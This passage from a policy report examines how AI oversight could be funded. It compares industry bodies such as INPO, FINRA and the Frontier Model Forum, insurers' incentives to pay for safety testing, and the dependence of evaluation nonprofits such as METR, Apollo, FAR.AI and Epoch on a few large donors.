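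FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and about a third of those were repeat offenders. These findings reflect badly on FINRA, but an outsider could never get such information from INPO.

An industry body with strong powers can still miss misconduct in activities those powers don't cover. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA pointed out that it had authority over his brokerage but not his investment advice, though its own review found that its examiners had also missed chances to ask better questions. An AI body with power only over tests before public release would have a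 similar gap, because developers use their strongest models internally first.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. It still had those six members in June 2026, according to its director's statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

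The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. A copy of its tax filing on the data site Siviq shows that the $2 million came from membership dues and that the Forum spent about half of it. If the four founders paid in the first year and all six members paid in the second, equal dues would be $500,000 per member in both years. But neither document lists dues by firm, so they don't show whether the largest members subsidize the others.

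Members have equal power over the board. According to the filing, each voting member can appoint one director, and the annual report lists six, one from each company. Most of the directors work in policy or public affairs. Unlike FINRA's board, this one has no outside directors.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must publish guidelines for managing its models' risks and show that its safety reviews can delay a release, according to the Forum's *Membership*. It must also support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding. These requirements are sensible, but the Forum lists no inspections after admission and no penalty for a company that stops meeting them.

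| Body | Why firms join | What it inspects | Penalty | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Their insurer requires it | Whole plants, about every two years | Bad grade among peers, higher premiums | Can shut down a reactor |
| Responsible Care, early years | Trade association requires it | Nothing independently | Expulsion, in theory | Collects and publishes emissions data |
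| FINRA | Federal law | Records and staff | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Approves rules and hears appeals |
| Frontier Model Forum | Choice | Evidence supplied on joining | None listed | No supervisor of the Forum |

By these standards the Forum resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO or FINRA. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Forum doesn't present itself as a regulator. Its mandates are to develop good practices, support research and help companies share information, and some of this can work without penalties.

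The best example is information-sharing, which might have warned the operators at Three Mile Island. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 they had exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so each member gets something useful in return for what it shares.

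Companies can still receive more than they share. The update does not show how many reports each company made, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies with the worst problems are sharing them. Members may also hesitate to share because of competition law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what rivals may tell each other.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added a shared system for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, which it described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

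The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. It raised $12 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

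One grant helped fund a 322-question test on practical virology, which developers and regulators can use to check whether a model would help someone work with dangerous viruses. Other projects deal with bacteria, hacking, AI agents and synthetic content. These are valuable public goods, but they cover the kinds of danger that developers already had reason to study. The Forum asks new members to show that they support independent research on AI's effects on society, but its own four workstreams cover biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and the companies' frameworks for managing severe risks.

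The fund has also moved closer to its corporate donors. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it until announcing its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. At most about $2.8 million of the original $12 million can be left after the two rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

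These sums are small compared with what governments spend, and even with what the same companies spend separately. The Forum's $3 million is less than a third of the American testing centre's budget. OpenAI's one-off pledge to the British institute's Alignment Project was about two and a half times the Forum's sum. A company that gives directly can choose the recipient and take the credit, rather than sharing both with its rivals through the Forum.

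### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also apply to AI developers. A disaster at one developer would hurt the others, and with only six companies, each would notice if another wasn't contributing. They could also afford serious inspections.

But American nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO. A utility in Georgia lost nothing if one in Illinois learned to run its reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see the research methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Professional inspectors with no ties to any developer would avoid much of this problem, though they would cost more and might know less about the newest systems.

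Developers also lack a mutual insurer that can charge careless members more. Nor do they have a regulator that can shut down a dangerous model as easily as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. The European Union has strong powers over models on its market, but testing before release remains voluntary in the United States. An inspector who found a serious problem would have to rely on embarrassing the developer, an approach that failed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

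Some developers now want a stronger body. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-like regulator to vet models with industry input (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). In September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

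The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

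Certifying auditors could give developers a strong reason to join, because they would lose business by staying out if customers came to insist on a certified audit. But the Authority would copy FINRA's structure without the two things that most distinguish FINRA from Responsible Care, a legal duty to join and a public agency above it. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, arguing that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

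### Self-regulation to forestall law

Industries often start to regulate themselves when they expect the government to regulate them. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens in the model can win a law, but they have to pay to organise a campaign. An industry can persuade them that the campaign isn't worth it by voluntarily making enough improvements.

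Suppose a law on testing AI models would be worth 30 to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them 12. They would gain 18 overall, so the industry has to offer voluntary testing worth at least 18 to them to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost 25, an offer worth 5 is enough. If it would cost more than 30, the industry needn't offer anything. Citizens who benefit from AI oversight are a latent group and find it expensive to organise, so the industry may be able to forestall a law with a small offer.

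Maxwell and his colleagues were nevertheless fairly positive about the result. Citizens who accept an offer worth 18 do as well as they would have under the law, and nobody has to pay for the campaign. The industry presumably prefers this outcome too, since it made the offer. They found some support in American data showing that toxic releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. Companies seem to have cleaned up partly because they feared new rules.

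Selfish motives alone are not a good reason to dismiss self-regulation. A voluntary test that catches a dangerous model is worth having, whatever the company's reason for paying for it. When no law is likely to pass, even a weak industry body may be better than nothing.

The reply depends on citizens knowing what the industry's offer is worth. Suppose a campaign would leave them 5 ahead, and the industry offers testing that they believe is worth 6 but is really worth 3. They will accept the testing instead of campaigning, and end up 2 worse off than if they had campaigned. Something like this could have happened with Responsible Care if the government had not collected emissions data. The industry also has to keep its promise after the campaigners have stopped, and reviving a campaign may take as much effort as starting one.

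The developers' plans fit the theory only partly. They began by asking for federal oversight, which they would probably not have done if they had simply wanted to keep the government out. Stan reports that they dropped that idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. But federal supervision might also have suited them if it had spared them stricter state rules.

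In October the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but said it left important questions open. Pressure for laws continued. In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and Representative Trahan released a new version of her federal bill.

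In the model, the industry offers the most when a campaign is cheap and likely to succeed. The three companies therefore have more reason to give their Authority real powers while these proposals are under consideration than if the proposals fail. It would be especially useful to agree now on a right to inspect members and publish the results, because the public could then see whether the companies kept their promises afterwards.

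## Insurers as funders of safety testing

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a financial reason to prevent them. The nuclear utilities' insurer, for example, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Other insurers have paid for laboratories, inspectors and crash tests that also protect people who aren't their customers. Whether insurers will do the same for AI depends on how much of the savings from preventing accidents they can keep, and on which harms they would have to pay for.

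### What an insurer gains from preventing a loss

Suppose AI accidents cost insurers 1,000 a year in claims. A laboratory that tested AI products and published the results would cost 20 a year and prevent 5% of those claims, a saving of 50. Because the published results would help every insurer's customers equally, each insurer would save only in proportion to its market share.

| Who pays for the laboratory | Cost to each payer | Saving to each payer | Net gain to each payer |
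|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer with 10% of the market | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| One insurer with 60% of the market | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Ten insurers with 10% each, jointly | 2 | 5 | 3 |

An insurer that funds safety testing alone needs 40% of the market to break even. Smaller insurers have to fund it together, but each would prefer to let the others pay because it would then gain 5 instead of 3.

If an insurer inspects a customer's factory and prevents claims worth three times the cost of the inspection, it keeps the whole saving, however small its market share. Insurers should therefore be more willing to pay for inspections than for research that anyone can use.

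Competition can also reduce the return on inspections. Suppose an inspector finds a fault that costs 20 to repair and would otherwise lead to claims of 8 a year for ten years. If the insurer pays for the repair, a rival can offer the safer customer a lower premium the next year, and the insurer recovers only 8 of the 20. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this point and cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. Its author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents.

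An insurer can avoid the problem by offering a discount and letting the customer pay for the repair, which works if the customer trusts the discount to last. Alternatively, the customers can own the insurer, as in a mutual, so they benefit from lower claims whether the mutual cuts premiums or keeps the money.

### Mills, boilers and electric wires

Zachariah Allen made his Rhode Island textile mill more resistant to fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so in 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual insurer. This company and similar ones that followed, known as the factory mutuals, inspected their members' mills and later tested sprinklers and other fire equipment. According to the company Allen helped found, early members' premiums fell by about half. But some of that saving probably came from turning away dangerous mills, which lowers an insurer's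 claims without preventing any fires.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and boiler insurers often spent more on inspections than on claims. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century. Stronger steel, state laws and a national boiler code also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

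Fire insurers needed published tests of electrical products, because the same faulty wire could start a fire in a building covered by any of them. In 1894 they paid for a small laboratory in Chicago, run by the engineer William Merrill, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Its mark came to determine whether a product was insurable and was later written into law, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers.

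Fees from manufacturers gradually replaced the insurers' money, so the laboratory could operate without the insurers but came to depend on the companies whose products it judged. Its influence on electrical products is clear, but its effect on the number of fires is much harder to measure because wiring and building rules were improving at the same time.

### What crash tests show

Car insurance provides better evidence. In 1959 three associations, whose members sold about 80% of American car insurance, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In the example, a group with 80% of the market would save 40 from a laboratory that cost it 20. Car insurers still fund the institute, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside.

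Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, who both worked for the institute, checked in 2011 whether its side-impact ratings predicted deaths on the road. In the test, a moving barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV strikes the driver's side of a car, which is then rated good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Teoh and Lund took American crashes from 2000 to 2009 in which another vehicle or object had struck the driver's side. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed by the estimated number involved, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. They included only models with side airbags as standard, so that the results would not simply show that airbags work.

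Drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal.

The authors had an interest in showing that their employer's tests were useful, and careful drivers may choose highly rated cars. But a driver's caution matters less once the crash has happened, and the steady improvement from one rating to the next is what a good test should produce. The study does not show how many lives the ratings saved, because carmakers might have strengthened their cars anyway. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but much of that fall came before the institute existed.

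Car insurers had unusually good reasons to fund safety testing. Crashes are common, the victims usually know at once who hit them, and nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance. A safer car therefore prevents claims that insurers would otherwise pay within a few years.

### Prevention or damage control

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers could outperform governments at regulating some kinds of behaviour. Insurers have large databases of past claims, which they use to sort customers by risk. They also have stronger motives than regulators, who are not paid for performance, as a condensed version from the Cato Institute puts it. The paper gives the example of housing, where most buyers can't tell how well a house would withstand a storm or an earthquake, but an insurer can price the difference.

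The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this case was over-optimistic. Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Abraham and Schwarcz think most of what insurers do to promote safety merely limits the carelessness that insurance encourages. For example, a firm might have ten accidents a year without insurance, fifteen with insurance, and twelve with insurance and inspections. The inspections would prevent three accidents a year, but the firm would still have two more than if it were uninsured.

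The two sides also disagree about competition. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that it motivates insurers to reduce risk, according to a review in Jotwell. Abraham and Schwarcz think it discourages them, because rivals can take a customer after the insurer has paid to make that customer safer. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on the type of prevention. Competition encourages an insurer to find a better way of telling safe customers from dangerous ones if it can keep the method to itself, but does little to encourage research that rivals can read.

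Evidence from fuel tanks fits both accounts. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied an American state that closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks from underground tanks, so that owners had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent. Yin and colleagues estimated that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years. But the public fund had done little to reward care, so the comparison shows only that insurance that rewards care prevents more leaks than insurance that doesn't. It doesn't show whether owners with no insurance would have been even more careful, or would have gone bankrupt after a leak and left others to pay for the cleanup.

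The strongest reason to expect insurance to reduce harm overall is that companies can go bankrupt. A company with $10 million in assets has little reason to care whether an accident causes $50 million or $100 million in damage, because it can't pay either amount in full. If the law requires it to buy $100 million of cover, its insurer will care, because the insurer would have to pay.

### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

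In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. The department hoped insurers would work out which precautions prevented attacks and charge less to customers who took them. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the market grew but did little to make computer systems more secure.

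Insurers struggled partly because attackers change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A wave of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised the industry in 2019 and 2020. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could honestly answer that its staff needed a second proof of identity to log in, even though it had forgotten to require one for some old accounts.

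Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a company could spend 10 on security and reduce its expected claims by 30. If its premium stays the same, the insurer saves the 30, and only a reduction in the company's uninsured losses could justify spending the 10.

Insurers did not pool enough information about cyberattacks either. Schwarcz and Wolff say some insurers may have avoided collecting details of an incident because people suing the customer might obtain those details. In 2022 Congress finally passed a law that would make companies in critical industries report attacks to the government.

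Tech Policy Press views insurers more favorably, saying that their nervousness in the 2010s helped make that second proof of identity standard. This fits with most of Schwarcz and Wolff's account, since they acknowledge that insurers sometimes demand specific precautions. Insurers seem to be better at spreading precautions that experts already recommend than at discovering which precautions work, and AI oversight still needs a lot of that discovery.

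### AI cover in late 2026

Most insurers began covering AI without deciding to, because their ordinary business policies did not mention it and so might require them to pay when an AI system caused a loss. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2026, such policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

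Many insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" a model that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

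More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because somebody accused it of using AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

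These figures overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn, since an insurer can get approval for an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. But an insurer that does exclude AI no longer pays for AI accidents, so it loses its reason to fund AI tests.

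A small specialist market has grown alongside the exclusions.

| Insurer or agent | What it offers | Highest cover per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if a model performs worse than an agreed target | Not stated by CSIS |
| Armilla AI | Covers errors, poor performance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Covers AI agents that meet its safety standard | $50 million |

AIUC comes closest to repeating the history of Underwriters Laboratories. To get insurance from AIUC, a company must be certified against AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named customer in February 2026. According to Fortune (2025), one of AIUC's founders was chief operating officer of METR, and another had worked at Anthropic.

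Tying a certificate to insurance should make it more trustworthy, because whoever pays the claims loses money if the test is too easy. But the company selling the policy doesn't always pay the claims. Armilla, for instance, sells policies backed by other insurers' money, so it may care more than they do about how many policies it sells. AIUC also gains when more companies adopt its standard. The market is too young to tell from claims whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

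Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Like boiler inspection, this monitoring benefits the insurer directly, so an insurer has reason to pay for it even without a large market share. The public would learn little from the monitoring unless Harbor shared what it found.

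Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund the shared work too, through a research body modelled on the highway institute and a common database of incidents. They cite a project that used malpractice insurers' records to find safer ways of giving anaesthetics. Judging by the earlier calculation, insurers will probably be hard to persuade while most of them are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. If they excluded nine tenths of the AI claims in that example, the laboratory would save them 5 a year instead of 50, so even together they would not pay 20 for it.

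Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the gap in cover to close. They point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint is about that same cyber insurance market. A large market for AI insurance would compensate more victims and give insurers a bigger stake in safety, but insurers might still set premiums by revenue.

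Developers whose models everyone else uses are especially hard to insure. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive can help a company plan for losses, but it gives no outsider a reason to inspect that company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, and forbid them from relying on captives alone.

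### Losses that never become claims

An insurer has a stake only in harm that leads to a claim. The policy has to cover the harm, someone has to trace it to the customer, and the insurer has to owe money for it. Much of what AI oversight should look for doesn't meet all three conditions.

An insurer can usually exclude a risk or leave the market when a policy comes up for renewal, so cover can end quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism cover so abruptly that construction projects stopped and the US government had to intervene. If premiums paid for AI tests, that funding might stop just after a disaster, when the public most needed to know what had gone wrong.

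Insurers, like developers, have little to fear from harm that nobody can trace, such as an AI system wrongly rejecting job applicants. Even when applicants sue, an insurer can save money by helping the employer defend itself instead of making the system fairer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study that found insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

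Insurers also have less interest in funding safety testing when harm takes decades to appear. Workers inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. An underwriter who sold a cheap policy in 1955 had probably retired by then. If chatbots harm children's development in ways that appear only in adulthood, today's insurers will have little reason to pay for research into those harms.

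For the largest disasters, the limit on cover matters most. Suppose a test would reduce the chance of an AI disaster costing $5 billion by one in a thousand. The test is worth $5 million to society, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save only $50,000 on average, so it would not pay $1 million for the test. Once the damage exceeds both the policy limit and the insured company's assets, neither the insurer nor the company has a financial reason to care how much worse it gets, as Noema points out.

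Some of this can be fixed. Noema proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the law let insurers cover those damages, they would have a reason to look for signs of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could handle disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything larger. A government's promise to pay gives everyone else less reason to prevent the disaster, so CSIS would make insurers and the industry pay first.

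No such arrangement would work for a gradual loss of public influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments may come to depend less on their citizens, whose votes and strikes might then achieve less each year. Those citizens would have no policy that covered this, no single company to sue and no agreed sum to claim, so even an insurer with the entire market would save nothing by measuring the change. It might prefer not to measure it, since it would sell more AI policies as companies handed more work to AI.

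## Evaluation nonprofits and their few donors

A philanthropist can pay for oversight simply out of concern for the strangers it protects, whereas an insurer gains from oversight only if it would otherwise have to pay a claim. Several of the nonprofits that test frontier models depend mainly on donations, and most of that money comes from a few very rich people.

### Why a donor would pay

Suppose a citizen would give up 0.2 pence to bring other people a pound of benefit. A billionaire who cares about others just as much, but to whom money matters a hundredth as much, would give up 20 pence. The billionaire therefore acts as if they had a stake of 0.2 and spends 4 in the square-root example, while the citizen spends almost nothing. Such a donor can turn a latent group into a privileged one without personally needing the protection. Similarly, the poorest actor in an earlier example paid the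 most because it cared the most.

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports his view that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority support among voters and a market.

Coefficient also pays for global health and farm animal welfare, so it weighs AI oversight against other causes. It could cut its AI spending because another cause had become more urgent, even if it still thought AI just as dangerous. So far it has raised its spending on both health and AI, although Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, mentions governments' retreat from development aid as one reason there is more to fund.

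### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers they help evaluate.

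The paper also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, with much of it coming from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap is expected by chance. If three evaluators each got a grant from one of ten funders at random, there would be a 28% chance that at least two of them shared a funder, but only a 1% chance that all three did. The concentration doesn't mean the funders coordinate, because a donor with most of the money will fund many evaluators even if every donor decides alone.

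The mapping can include only ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Outside testing is less independent than it looks if the missing ties are mostly confidential payments from developers, and funding is less concentrated if they are mostly small private gifts. The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so a quick benchmark run counts as much as an evaluation that took months.

### The largest donors

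Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than four times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

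Much of this money pays for research and training rather than oversight. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment. But the sums for oversight are also large. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and publishes data on AI progress.

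Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger writes that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and that over $200 million of it came from other donors, so the couple provided roughly four fifths.

The other established donors are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and mostly related to AI. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started a $10 million programme for AI safety research in 2025.

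Money from AI companies' founders and shareholders could soon exceed all of this. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, also plans to fund work on AI's risks. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to oversight.

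*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on this funding, gets some of the sums wrong. It says that Coefficient has given about $336 million to all causes since 2011, whereas Smith puts the total at $7 billion. The essay also gives $336 million as Coefficient's AI safety funding since 2017, so it seems to have mixed up the two totals. It describes the Anthropic pledges as roughly seven times $336 million, when they are more than a hundred times that amount. Correcting these errors strengthens the essay's main complaint. It estimates that Coefficient provides 30% to 40% of AI safety funding, but in 2025 Coefficient committed about eight times as much as Tallinn's fund and the Schmidt programme combined.

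Some evaluators get almost all their donations from Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. The other listed donors together gave about $2.2 million over several years, a tenth of what Coefficient gave in October 2026 alone. Epoch also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower. But Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and no other listed donor has given enough to sustain that if Coefficient stops.

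### What evaluators accept from developers

Evaluators have very different rules about money from AI developers. The table is based on METR's *Why donate?*, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* and Epoch's list of funders.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, apart from free tokens | No donations by frontier developers' employees or at their direction |
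| Apollo Research | Usually market rates | No fees that depend on the result, and no separate grants or investment from companies it evaluates |
| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical, up to 10% of its revenue | Keeps the right to publish what isn't confidential |
| Epoch AI | At least what industry consultants charge | Seeks full editorial control over what it publishes |

METR's accounts are consistent with its rule. Its 2024 tax filing, as summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, with 99.7% from contributions and none from selling services. METR has since taken a small contract with the European AI Office. At the end of 2024 it had $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

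METR has more donors than Epoch. Its first large funding came from the Audacious Project, which brings many donors together. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the funding, of which METR's share was about $17 million. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

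The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR gives up more money under the ban as those employees get richer. Some of their money may still reach METR, because it accepts grants from pooled funds, and an employee can give to such a fund without directing the money to METR.

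Apollo takes the opposite approach and argues that developers should pay fairly for the work. Charging developers keeps donors from subsidizing their tests, but a developer that pays can also take its business elsewhere. In January 2026 Apollo changed from a nonprofit project into a company with a public-benefit mission, raised money from investors and began building products to monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo might now gain from finding dangers that its products address, and lose business by offending customers.

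FAR.AI caps developer funding at 10% of its total income, which limits developers' influence but makes the organisation more vulnerable to losing donors. Suppose it gets 27 units of income from donors and 3 from developers. If donors halve their gifts to 13.5, it can accept only 1.5 from developers under the cap, and total income falls from 30 to 15. Without the cap, developers could have kept paying 3 or replaced the lost donations.

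Outsiders would find it hard to check the cap from tax filings. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a summary of those filings, lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About 80% came from National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors whose names don't appear in the filings. FAR.AI itself names its main supporters, including Coefficient, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and promises to disclose the fraction of its revenue from consulting for developers.

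Epoch's experience shows why evaluators have to disclose their industry ties early. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

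### What happened after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a charitable programme called the Future Fund in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

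Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. In 2023 FTX's new managers sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, about $6.5 million it had received. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Such repayments can do more damage than losing future gifts. An organisation that gets 40% of its annual budget from one donor has 60% left if the donor fails, but only 20% if it must also return the previous year's gift.

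*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse cut AI safety funding by about $32 million a year. Coefficient spent more than five times that in 2024, so the field as a whole recovered. But it came to depend more on its largest remaining donor, and the later grants couldn't help any group that had already closed.

An evaluator's income can also collapse without any scandal. The essay reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American nonprofits often record a multiyear grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so the drop doesn't prove that a donor withdrew support. Redwood survived on its savings, and in November 2025 it received $36 million from Coefficient. An evaluator with no savings would have had to lay off its researchers before that grant arrived.

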